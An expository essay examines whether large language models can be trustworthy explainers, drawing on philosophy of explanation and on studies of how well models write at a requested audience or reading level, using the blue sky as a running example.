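# Whether large language models can be trustworthy explainers

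## What a trustworthy explainer must do, and how a language model writes an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of existing text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to find out about illnesses, contracts, homework and the news, and often name the audience, asking, for example, "explain this to a ten-year-old". Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe conversational models as a primary tool for seeking information and a rival to search engines for questions that require synthesis. Whether these explanations deserve belief depends partly on how the models work and partly on what an explanation should do.

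A good answer to "Why is the sky blue?" depends on who asks. A six-year-old might be told that sunlight is a mixture of all the colours of the rainbow, and that air scatters blue light much more than red, so blue light reaches our eyes from every part of the sky. A physics student probably knows this already, and may want to hear that air molecules are far smaller than the wavelength of light, that scattering by such small particles varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength, and that blue light at 450 nanometres therefore scatters about six times as strongly as red light at 700. Both answers are true, but neither would serve the other person. The popular answer that the sky reflects the blue of the sea is false, even though its length and vocabulary suit the child.

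### What an explanation is

An explanation answers a why, how or what question by picking out, from everything true about the subject, what matters to the person asking. The idea that explanations are answers owes much to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whose book *The Scientific Image* (1980) showed that the same wording can express different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he chose the apple over the other fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't give it back, but not why he passed over the other fruit. Van Fraassen called the set of alternatives the asker has in mind the *contrast-class*.

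A question also depends on the kind of reason the asker wants. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually expects to hear something like "we have company coming". A son who replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb is being impudent. If the two of them are rewiring the house, however, the same reply may be just what the father needs. Formally, van Fraassen identifies a why-question Q with three things:

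Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

Here P is the topic (the fact to be explained), X is the contrast-class (a set of alternatives that includes P), and R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives such an answer is committed to four claims: P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A bears the relation R to P and X.

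When the child asks why the sky is blue, X is probably a loose set of other colours. But violet light has a shorter wavelength than blue and scatters even more strongly, and a student who has noticed this may be asking why the sky is blue *rather than violet*. The inverse-fourth-power law doesn't answer that question, because on its own it favours violet. The student needs to hear that sunlight contains less violet than blue and that the human eye is less sensitive to violet.

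Explanations also select among causes. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to tall shrubs at the bend. All of them may be right. On this view, facts become an explanation only in relation to somebody's question, so having all the facts, as an omniscient being would, is not enough to have an explanation.

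According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon identified a well-known weakness in the theory, which is that it places no restrictions on R. One could define a relation of "astral influence" between deaths and the positions of the stars, and the stars would then explain when a person died. Van Fraassen can reply that modern science recognizes no such relation, but then it is mainly accepted science, not his theory, that separates explanations from non-explanations. Someone who wants an astrological reason can receive one that fits the question exactly, so an explainer must do more than give askers the kind of answer they want.

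In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes rather than the complete chain, as when an adult explains to a child why a bouncing ball stops. They find statistics unsatisfying unless a cause comes with them. Explanation is also social. It is part of a conversation, and the explainer adapts it to what they think the listener already believes.

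Miller also discusses what-questions and how-questions. Answering a what-question requires inferring unobserved events from observed ones, answering a how-question requires working out which changes would have prevented an event, and answering a why-question requires imagining alternatives that never occurred. Miller wrote the review for designers of systems that explain decisions, and it concentrates on particular events more than on general scientific facts, so its findings apply to the colour of the sky only by extension. The findings about conversation extend most easily, because a person who asks a chatbot a question is already in something like a conversation.

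### Three requirements

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a cooperative conversation follow four maxims, and the psychologist Denis Hilton applied them to explanation. In Miller's summary, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. The maxims and van Fraassen's analysis together yield three requirements for an explainer.

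An explanation must be accurate, which means that its statements are true and its omissions don't lead the reader to a false conclusion. A simplification that misleads the reader is an *oversimplification*. Leaving out the inverse fourth power when explaining to a six-year-old why the sky is blue is not an oversimplification, because it does the child no harm.

An explanation must also fit its reader. It has to address the contrast and the kind of reason the reader has in mind, at a suitable *explanation level*, meaning how much prior knowledge it assumes and how difficult its language is. A readability score, which a program computes from features such as sentence length and word length, estimates the difficulty of the language but not the prior knowledge a reader needs, such as having heard of wavelengths.

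Lastly, an explanation must signal where it may be wrong. People usually ask for explanations because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to catch a mistake. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) calls this requirement epistemic humility, meaning that a system should show its limits when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. According to the paper, a standard disclaimer is not enough. The signal should help the user decide what to do next, and it should remain when the user pushes back or asks for confirmation. The paper also distinguishes humility from accuracy, since a system can state a correct answer with more certainty than is justified, or fabricate an answer but rightly mark it as unverified.

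Karnatak and colleagues add that users must be able to inspect and contest the basis of an answer, and that systems must treat users as people whose knowledge counts. Marchal and colleagues likewise ask for falsifiability as well as competence. Both proposals are normative, so they support the view that accuracy alone is not enough but do not measure how often any model meets the standard.

These requirements can conflict. In an experiment that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether the explanation was correct) and completeness (whether it covered all the underlying causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate picture of how the recommender worked, but required more effort. Participants least preferred sound but incomplete explanations and asked for clarification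 more often when given them, so an explanation can be correct and still be bad.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

None of the three requirements depends on whether readers believe the explanation. Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone or something that is trustworthy. A reader who has checked twenty of a model's chemistry answers and found them correct has some justification for believing the next one, but that trust is well-grounded only if the model is reliable on that sort of question. People also normally trust someone or something to do a particular thing, so a model might deserve trust on the colour of the sky but not on the side effects of a rare drug.

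Many philosophers hold that trust involves more than reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed, not betrayed, when it breaks. Some conclude that a trustworthy party needs a particular motive, such as goodwill, and it is doubtful that a language model has such a motive. Karnatak and colleagues avoid this problem by examining how a system's outputs function for users, without assuming that the system believes or knows anything. "Trustworthy" then means only that the system deserves reliance for a given task, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to accept an explanation.

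The distinction affects which evidence counts. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. A survey can measure that willingness, but a high score would show only that people trust the system. People also sometimes prefer explanations that are less likely to be true. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, which Miller reports, participants tended to attribute a patient's symptoms to a single illness even when a combination of illnesses was more probable. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues that more trust is a poor goal, since the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust. She suggests that people should instead aim to place and refuse trust intelligently.

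### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, in which weighted connections join many layers of simple units. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account of how it works. Training adjusts the weights so that the network becomes better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For each possible next token, the model computes a probability given all the tokens before it:

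P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For example, the network may give the token "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". To write a passage, such as an explanation of why the sky is blue, the program selects a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The basic procedure has no separate step that checks a sentence against a physics textbook.

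Inside the network, each token begins as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. Training tends to give similar numbers to tokens that people use in similar ways, so "blue" is closer to "violet" than to "Thursday". At each layer, a mechanism called attention then revises the numbers based on the surrounding text. For example, attention lets the model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

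Developers train a chatbot in two stages. During *pretraining*, the network learns to predict text from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words. The resulting model can continue a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given only "Why is the sky blue?", it might well continue with more questions, as if completing a quiz sheet. During *post-training*, developers train the model on examples of prompts with good responses, then adjust it using people's rankings of alternative responses so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. Some developers also have other models grade answers against written criteria. Training on rankings improves the qualities that raters can recognize, but a rater who does not know the physics may prefer a clear explanation to a correct one.

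During an ordinary conversation, the model's weights do not change, and it receives information about a particular reader as text. The developer of a tutoring application might place a *system prompt* before the conversation, such as an instruction to use short sentences for primary-school pupils. The user's message, or *user prompt*, comes after it. Adding "for a ten-year-old" changes the text the model is continuing, and therefore the probabilities of the words that follow. A *static instruction* is one that is written once and does not change with what the reader turns out to know. The reader's later replies also become part of the text.

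Many products add *retrieval*, in which a search program looks for documents relevant to the question, often by comparing embeddings, and inserts passages from them into the model's input. The model can then use material it did not learn in training, and the reader may get a source to check. Without retrieval or another tool, the model relies on information stored in its weights during training.

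Researchers have to study trained language models to find out whether they can reason or explain. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model can't do these things because it merely predicts words. Anyone who argues this way overlooks post-training and treats the task that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system can do. Success on a test is not conclusive either, because a model may have seen the questions during training or may rely on superficial patterns that happen to go with the right answers.

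### The sceptical argument

A careful sceptic therefore needs more than the observation that models predict words. The argument against language models as trustworthy explainers can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. *Models follow fixed instructions about their audience.* "Explain this to a ten-year-old" describes a typical child. It contains no information about the actual child, who may know all about prisms and have never heard of molecules. A teacher would notice the puzzled face and start again. A model that writes in the style that usually goes with the phrase has fitted its explanation to a label.
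2. *Models hallucinate.* They present plausible falsehoods as fact, since learning which text is likely differs from learning which statements are true. The false sentences are as fluent and assured as the true ones, which leaves the reader with neither accuracy nor a warning.
3. *Models group things without classifying them.* Grouping by resemblance, or clustering, involves no standard that makes one grouping correct, while classification assigns items by a standard under which the assignment can be right or wrong. The blue of the sky and the blue of an iris both come from scattering, whereas blue paint contains a pigment that absorbs other colours. People nevertheless call all three "blue" in much the same kinds of sentence. A model that has learned only from patterns of use, the sceptic argues, does not know what makes each of them blue.

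Therefore, the sceptic concludes, a language model cannot be a trustworthy explainer.

An explainer has to meet every requirement, so any one of the premises would be enough to disqualify models on the tasks where it holds. But some premises support a stronger conclusion than others. Static instructions and hallucination are faults that a different model or a better-designed product might not have. The claim that models cannot be trustworthy explainers rests mainly on the premise about clustering. If models rely only on resemblance, their correct answers give little reason to trust them on the next unfamiliar question.

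This worry has respectable empirical support. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated form of scepticism which holds that models succeed largely by interpolation, handling cases sufficiently similar to their training examples but failing to generalize reliably beyond them. Sceptics point to tasks on which performance collapses after a superficial change of wording. On this view, explaining why the sky is blue is an easy case. Many books and web pages explain it, for children and for physicists, so a sceptic can grant that a model explains it well without giving up any of the three premises.

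## Asking for an explanation level in the prompt

The simplest way to get an explanation for a particular kind of reader is to name the reader in the prompt. In *ChatGPT defines 10 concrete terms*, Bill Benzon (2024) tried this on ten everyday words: cat, rain, tulip, car, food, tree, fire, wind, hole and animal. He first asked ChatGPT to define them without naming an audience. In separate sessions, he then asked for definitions appropriate for a five-year-old and for an eleven-year-old. For five of the words, he also asked for definitions that a professional biologist might give.

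Benzon asked ChatGPT for definitions at four levels, including a generic one, but he could make out only three, which he called generic, child and scientific. When the prompt named no audience, ChatGPT defined a cat as "a small domesticated carnivorous mammal" with soft fur and retractile claws. The biologist's version added the family Felidae and the order Carnivora. For the five-year-old, a cat was "a soft, furry friend", rain was the sky crying, and a car was "a big, shiny toy that takes us places". The definitions for the eleven-year-old were slightly longer but otherwise much the same, with a car described as a big metal box that "goes vroom vroom" and rain falling "like tears from clouds".

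Benzon mentioned children only to get rid of abstract words such as "organism". This worked better than telling ChatGPT to avoid abstract terms. After that instruction, it still defined animals as "living organisms" and fire as "a chemical reaction".

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern commented that the trial was unsurprising because writing for children is plentiful online. Examples include children's dictionaries, the Simple English Wikipedia, school anthologies, parodies that retell something as a children's story, and centuries of children's books, often with a recommended age attached. Benzon later added a note to the post agreeing that this more or less answered his question about where the levels came from.

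Gwern also thought the definitions were bad, and insulting to an eleven-year-old. Wordsmyth, an online dictionary for children, defines a cat as "a small, furry mammal with whiskers, short ears, and a long tail". It mentions that cats catch mice and rats, and has a second entry for lions and tigers. Gwern remarked that ChatGPT's definitions would have been better if it had memorized such a dictionary. In the session about abstract terms, ChatGPT came close to the dictionary's wording, describing a cat as a small, furry mammal with sharp claws, pointed ears and a long tail. So the model could write a suitable definition, but the words "eleven-year-old child" in the prompt did not lead it to do so.

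Benzon's trial is limited evidence because he published only one response to each prompt, used a version of ChatGPT that is now old, and had no child read the results. But it raises the questions of whether a model can produce distinct levels on request and whether those levels suit their intended readers. Larger studies have since examined both.

### How naming an audience changes the text

An audience instruction, like the rest of a prompt, works by changing the text that the model continues. For example, *Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations* (Qiu, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) uses prompt templates that begin "Following is an explanation towards", name an audience, state the fact that needs explaining, and stop at the word "because". The model then continues the sentence.

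Suppose the fact to be explained is that the sky is blue. In the training text, "air" is more likely than "atmosphere" after words that suggest a young reader, and the reverse is true after words that suggest a physicist. Each simple word the model writes then becomes part of the text and makes further simple words more likely.

In *Classroom AI* (2026), Oh, Whang and colleagues examined this shift inside a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by training it further on selected examples to make one version for early primary school and another for adults. They gave both versions the opening "The sky is blue because" and looked at which words each layer favoured. The children's version replaced words like "atmosphere" with simpler ones like "air", while words such as "wavelength" came up inside the adult version. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and a prompt changes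 only its input, but both make some continuations more probable than others.

In the comments on Benzon's trial, Benzon and another commenter disagreed about how a model could learn to connect the phrase "five-year-old" with a kind of language. Benzon thought this required labelled data, such as stories someone had marked as children's stories. The other commenter replied that developers do not label the text, and that a model learns such categories because they help it predict. Benzon then explained that by labels he meant only that children's books usually come with words identifying them as such.

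In machine learning, labelled data usually means examples to which people have attached the right answer, and pretraining doesn't need any. But a phrase like "recommended age 6–7" is part of the training text, and a model will predict what follows it more accurately if it assigns higher probability to short words and familiar things. The example prompts and responses used in post-training are closer to labelled data in the usual sense, and some of those prompts presumably name an audience.

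Gwern was probably right that text for children is abundant, but it may still be scarce relative to other text. Oh and colleagues measured how unexpected their fine-tuned models' answers were compared with ordinary text. Answers for the lowest grades were the most unexpected, which suggests that text at that level is less common in training data. That scarcity would help explain their finding that models asked to "answer for 3rd graders" tend to write above that level.

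Audiences differ in their interests as well as their level. Qiu, Rudzicz and Zhu collected 100 facts or phenomena, each with three possible audiences, and wrote an explanation for each audience by hand. They used embeddings to compare the models' explanations with their own, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. The models' explanations scored 0.599 on average when the prompt named only the audience, 0.602 when it named only what the audience wanted to know about, and 0.634 when it named both. The gain is small, and a good explanation need not resemble the researchers' own. Still, the result fits van Fraassen's view that an explanation answers a particular question, since a prompt that says only "for students" doesn't specify what the students are asking.

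### Measuring the level of a text

Most studies of level instructions rely on readability scores. The commonest is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the year of US schooling that a reader needs. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, a study of health information, give the formula as:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here are two versions of one explanation:

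- *Simple:* "Air scatters blue light more than red light, so the sky looks blue."
- *Technical:* "Molecules in the atmosphere scatter short wavelengths of sunlight more strongly than long ones, which makes the sky appear blue."

The simple version has 13 words and 14 syllables, and the technical version has 20 words and 29 syllables. Their grades are:

- *Simple:* 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × (14 ÷ 13) − 15.59 = 2.2
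- *Technical:* 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × (29 ÷ 20) − 15.59 = 9.3

The formula puts the simple version at a second-grade level and the technical one at a ninth-grade level, which seems about right. But it uses only counts of sentences, words and syllables. Swapping "blue light" and "red light" in the simple version makes the sentence false but leaves its grade at 2.2. The formula also rates "elephant" as harder than "flux" because it has more syllables, and it doesn't account for what the reader already knows. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (2026) also points out that such formulas measure neither comprehension nor accuracy.

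Other formulas use slightly different inputs. The Dale–Chall score, for instance, checks words against a list of 3,000 that are familiar to most readers. Different formulas can place the same text several grades apart.

Readability scores are still useful because difficult language keeps people from understanding. *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education* (2026) describes an earlier study in which simplifying foot-care advice from a grade 11 to a grade 6 reading level raised the share of students who could understand it unaided from under 20% to over 60%. Text with a lower grade-level score removes one obstacle for the reader, but others may remain.

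### Whether people agree with the label

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the level of explanations. They had GPT-4 generate about 30,000 why-questions, then removed duplicates and highly specialized questions. This left 13,392, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" Slightly more than half concern subjects outside science and technology, such as law and history. They then told GPT-4 to explain the answers to people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate-school education. They also told it to leave out ornamental words, because it tended to add phrases like "playing in the park" to the elementary-school explanations.

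In one experiment, participants imagined themselves as educators and read explanations for 400 of the questions without knowing the intended level. Three people judged the level of each explanation, and the majority view counted. GPT-4's explanations matched their intended level about 50% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing among three levels. Participants thought most of the explanations suited high school, which was also the level GPT-4's explanations most resembled when the prompt named no audience.

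For comparison, the researchers found explanations on the web for 40 of the questions. They searched research papers for the graduate level, blogs and general web pages for high school, and the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" for elementary school. These explanations matched their intended level 79% of the time. The human-written texts had some advantage, since the researchers could pick them from places that already serve each kind of reader. Still, the result shows that people can recognize the three levels fairly well when the texts clearly differ.

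Readability scores may explain why the levels overlapped. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher numbers mean easier text, GPT-4's explanations averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduate school. These averages are in the right order, but most of the explanations fell between high-school and college difficulty. For the lower levels, GPT-4 used fewer sentences and fewer uncommon words, but its sentences were hardly shorter, averaging 18 words for elementary school and 20 for graduate school. By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, text with 18-word sentences scores above grade 3 even if every word has only one syllable. Two of the three other models tested also kept the levels in order but close together. The third, a small version of DeepSeek R1, barely separated them.

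Participants judged some of the graduate-level and high-school explanations to be suitable for elementary school. Joshi and colleagues found that the questions behind these explanations tended to resemble questions on the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. This makes sense if an audience instruction is only one of many cues that affect the answer. When most of the training text about a question is written for beginners, the model may write for beginners too, even if the prompt asks for a graduate-level explanation.

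A separate experiment asked readers about their own needs. The participants were adults whose education had ended at elementary school or high school, or who had graduate degrees in physics or psychology. Each saw a question with an explanation at a random level and said whether the explanation introduced a concept that was new to them. If it didn't, they got a more advanced explanation. If it did, they said whether the concept connected with something they already knew, and they got a simpler explanation if it didn't. An explanation counted as informative only if it introduced a new concept that the reader could connect with existing knowledge.

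On this measure, the human-curated explanations were on average about 20% more informative than GPT-4's, even though the researchers had chosen GPT-4 explanations that earlier participants had judged to be at the right level. GPT-4's explanations were about as informative as the human-curated ones for the two less educated groups, but much less informative for graduates. Physics graduates found GPT-4's graduate-level explanation informative for only 19% of questions. A low score is partly inevitable, because it is hard to tell a physicist anything new about why the sky is blue, but graduates found the human-curated explanations informative more often.

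Joshi and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in both experiments. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the 50% figure should not be taken as an estimate for current models. No children took part, so "elementary school" here means adults with little schooling. The results are still good evidence that a model can follow the wording of an instruction about level but give an explanation at the wrong level.

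### Five levels from newer models

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. They used 98 scientific queries in fields such as biology, computer science and photonics, each with an expert-written answer. In a single prompt, they asked the model to rewrite the expert's answer in five versions, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher.

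The researchers measured each version's jargon (the percentage of words missing from the Dale–Chall list of familiar words), information (the number of separate facts, as counted by another model), and length in characters. A set of five versions passed on a measure only if the measure rose at every one of the four steps from college student to senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning did best on jargon, passing for 46% of the queries.

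They then repeated the test with a wider range of audiences, taken from a video series by the magazine *WIRED*: child, teenager, college student, graduate student and expert. The table gives the percentage of queries for which each measure rose at all four steps, first for the narrow range, then for the wide one.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 → 18 | 32 → 51 | 98 → 100 |
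| GPT-5 mini | 13 → 27 | 14 → 36 | 77 → 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 → 60 | 43 → 46 | 100 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 46 → 80 | 33 → 41 | 87 → 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 → 47 | 24 → 37 | 99 → 98 |

The 46% should be compared with about 6%, which is how often all four steps would go up if each were a coin toss. Most of the models did much better than that even on the narrow range, but GPT-5.1 did not, at least for jargon. The results for individual steps are more informative. From the college student to the junior PhD student, every model increased jargon for at least 88% of the queries. From the postdoctoral researcher to the senior researcher, the best model increased it for 77% and GPT-5.1 for only 28%.

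This may not be due entirely to the models. A senior researcher may not want more jargon than a postdoctoral researcher in the same field, and a human writer might not be able to produce reliably different texts for the two. The wide range is a fairer test of what most people ask for, and the best model ordered the jargon correctly for 80% of the queries in that range. Every model used more jargon for a teenager than for a child at least 98% of the time. But the wide range is partly unrealistic, because children rarely ask about topics such as optomechanical cooling.

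Length rose much more reliably than jargon or information. This can be a problem because a longer text is not necessarily more advanced. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the term "meta-reason" in its version for senior PhD students, then explained the term in plain language in its version for postdoctoral researchers, which made the text longer but easier. Even with the wide range, no model raised all three measures at every step for more than 34% of the queries.

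Panigrahi and August chose these measures after a study with 16 people, most of them with a research or technical background. Participants explored unfamiliar scientific topics with an ordinary chatbot and with one that had a complexity slider, which switched between five versions of the answer. Thirteen of the 16 liked the slider's flexibility, and 13 found the complexity of the ordinary chatbot's answers inconsistent. Seven ended up typing the level they wanted into a follow-up message. But ten said the slider's levels needed to be more distinct, and some could hardly tell levels one and two apart, or four and five.

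### Health information at a requested grade

The US National Institutes of Health recommends a sixth-grade reading level for medical information, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials*. Their review covers 30 studies of patient materials that models wrote from scratch. Only three of the recorded results met that level. Most of these studies tried a single prompt, and the prompts varied, so the review is better evidence of what models usually produce than of how well they can follow an instruction about reading level.

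In *Evaluating Large Language Model Adherence to Targeted 5th-Grade Readability Standards*, Shafau, Wahl and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini 12 questions about diabetes, cancer and heart disease, with and without a request for a fifth-grade reading level. Without the request, each chatbot's average Flesch–Kincaid grade was between 11.5 and 12.0. With it, the averages were between 5.3 and 7.7. The effect was large, but one chatbot still averaged more than two grades above the target. The researchers did not measure whether the simpler answers were accurate.

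Whether a model meets a requested reading level can depend on the readability formula. Cohen, Tailor and colleagues (2026), in *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, asked for seventh-grade leaflets about rare eye diseases. Gemini's leaflets scored 6.3 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which meets the target, but 10.1 on the Coleman–Liau formula, which does not. The study also asked eye specialists, but not patients, to choose between leaflets. The specialists said they would give patients ChatGPT's harder leaflets over Gemini's and Copilot's 82% of the time.

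Qiu, Huang and colleagues checked the content of models' answers as well as their difficulty. Their test, RephQA, has 533 questions that patients commonly ask, with reference answers from public-health websites. They asked 25 models to write at grade 6 and to avoid professional medical terms. Many models wrote text that was too easy. On questions asking for advice, GPT-4.1 averaged grade 3.7 and o4-mini averaged 3.1. Some wrote text that was too hard, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 9.0. The researchers also asked four models to write at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. The text generally became harder as the requested grade rose, but it stayed below the targets, and the gap was larger at higher grades.

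To estimate accuracy, the researchers wrote a multiple-choice question for each item with a model's help. A second model then answered the question using the explanation being tested. If the explanation left out or garbled the relevant fact, the second model would probably choose wrongly. This method measures whether an explanation contains the important information, so it does not distinguish omissions from false statements.

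With the grade-6 instruction, accuracy on advice questions ranged from 62% to 81% across the 25 models. Definition questions were easier, averaging 84%. The researchers also compared answers with and without the instruction for a few small models, and the effect varied. On advice questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 69.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B's stayed at about 73%. The reading level of Qwen's answers dropped from grade 7.9 to grade 3.6, well below the requested 6, while Llama's dropped from 7.6 to 5.2. It seems plausible that Qwen lost more information because it simplified more than instructed.

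Rewarding readability during further training had similar drawbacks. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained small models to write near grade 6 with few professional terms, using a variant of reinforcement learning that singles out those terms. Llama's accuracy on advice questions then fell to 65%. One of the trained models, asked about cholesterol drugs, named statins and covered the other types in one vague sentence. Later evidence addresses whether simplification makes explanations false as well as less detailed.

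### What a level instruction controls

In these studies, naming a level changed the text in roughly the direction requested, but the errors went in different directions. GPT-4's elementary-school explanations were too hard, and many of the sixth-grade health answers were too easy. One instruction named a kind of reader and the other a grade on a readability formula, and the models also differed. Because the error can go either way, a user can't correct for it by always asking for a slightly lower level.

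Models miss the requested level partly because they have no reliable way to check whether they have reached it. When Qiu, Huang and colleagues asked models to identify the reading level of finished answers, the models did best on middle-school text and very poorly on high-school and college text. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) provided such a check in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, defining five levels as ranges on the average of four readability formulas. With a single prompt, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash produced passages in the right range only 21% to 32% of the time.

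The researchers then used a conventional program to control the revisions. The program calculates the score and, if the text is outside the range, has the model replace some words or restructure some sentences. It accepts the change only if the score reaches the range or moves closer to its centre, and if enough of the original names, numbers and keywords remain. After at most five rounds, between 92% and 99% of passages were in the right range. The gap between this result and the single-prompt result is very large, although the two are not perfectly comparable because this test started from existing passages and the single-prompt test started from a topic.

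Zhou and colleagues caution that this controls the score on a formula, not how difficult the text is for human readers. Their check also detects missing content but not altered content. It would probably accept the sentence about the sky with red and blue light swapped, because every keyword is still there.

Matching an explanation to a reader's prior knowledge is harder than matching it to their reading level. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of GPT-4o-mini for different grades, and their answers matched the intended reading level 36 percentage points more often than prompted answers did. Adults who compared the answers mostly put them in the intended order. But one participant noted that a young child would struggle to understand what a layer of a computer network is, however clearly the model explained it. The researchers agree, and add that organizational culture, even explained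 in short words, may mean little to a child with no experience of organizations.

The sceptic's first premise, that models merely follow a fixed instruction about their audience, overstates how well they follow it. Someone who asks for an explanation "for a ten-year-old" can expect more common words and usually a shorter text, but cannot rely on getting the level they asked for. The sceptic is still right that the phrase describes a typical child and not the child who is asking.

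## A fixed instruction and a reader who changes

A good teacher keeps learning about the reader while explaining, and a chatbot can in principle do the same from the reader's replies.

Suppose a developer has told a science chatbot, in its system prompt, to write for ten-year-olds. A reader asks why the sky is blue, and the chatbot answers that air scatters blue light more than red. The reader replies, "I know short wavelengths scatter more, but the sun isn't blue, so where does the blue light come from?" The chatbot's next sentence could be any of these:

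- *Level set once:* "The air bounces blue light all over the sky, like a ball in a pinball machine."
- *Level inferred from the wording:* "Scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength, so blue light scatters about six times as strongly as red."
- *Adaptive explanation:* "Sunlight looks white, but it is a mixture of all the colours, including blue."

The pinball sentence suits a typical ten-year-old but repeats what this reader already knows. The inverse fourth power responds to the word "wavelengths", which suggests an older reader, but it doesn't answer the question either. Only the last sentence supplies the missing fact. An *adaptive explanation* is one that the explainer revises based on evidence of what a particular reader understands. To check that the revision worked, the chatbot could ask the reader why the sun looks redder at sunset, when its light passes through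 more air.

An instruction can stay fixed while the explanation adapts to the reader. For example, a developer could write "find out what the reader already knows before you explain". Researchers do not always use "adaptive" this way. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of mathematics tutoring, measures "adaptivity" by whether a model follows a static student profile in its system prompt. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, point out that good teaching changes the learner, so a profile that was right at the start goes out of date as the teaching succeeds.

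### What a model infers from the reader's wording

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a *user model* as the inferences a language model makes about a user during their interaction. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looked for such inferences inside Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the numbers inside the network as input, on thousands of artificial conversations with users who differed in age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The probes identified the correct group more than 90% of the time.

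*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on what this shows. It describes a classifier trained on the words and short letter sequences in the same conversations, without a language model. This classifier identified the user's education 97% of the time, against 96% for the best probe. The probes may therefore have picked up only the wording of the messages, which has to pass through the network anyway. Llama 2 may still have a user model, but a proper test would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the answer.

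Changing a model's inference about a user and observing the effect is a stronger test than reading the inference. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports such a test on several families of models. When the researchers changed what a model had inferred about a user's intentions, its decision to refuse or answer the same request also changed. So models do act on inferences about users. But a user's intentions are different from their knowledge, and education is only a rough guide to what they know, since a law graduate, for example, may never have learned that sunlight contains blue light.

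### Diagnosing what the reader is missing

To adapt, an explainer has to diagnose a gap in the reader's understanding, remember it, change the explanation, and check the result. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from tutoring.

Before a reader has said anything, a model can only estimate what people generally find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models do this, using 4,183 questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers gave the models each question with its correct answer and had them estimate its difficulty. They then compared the models' difficulty rankings with rankings based on real students' results, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

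The models averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. The models' estimates clustered towards the easy end and agreed more with each other than with the students' results. One likely reason is that the same questions are no longer hard for both models and students. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models.

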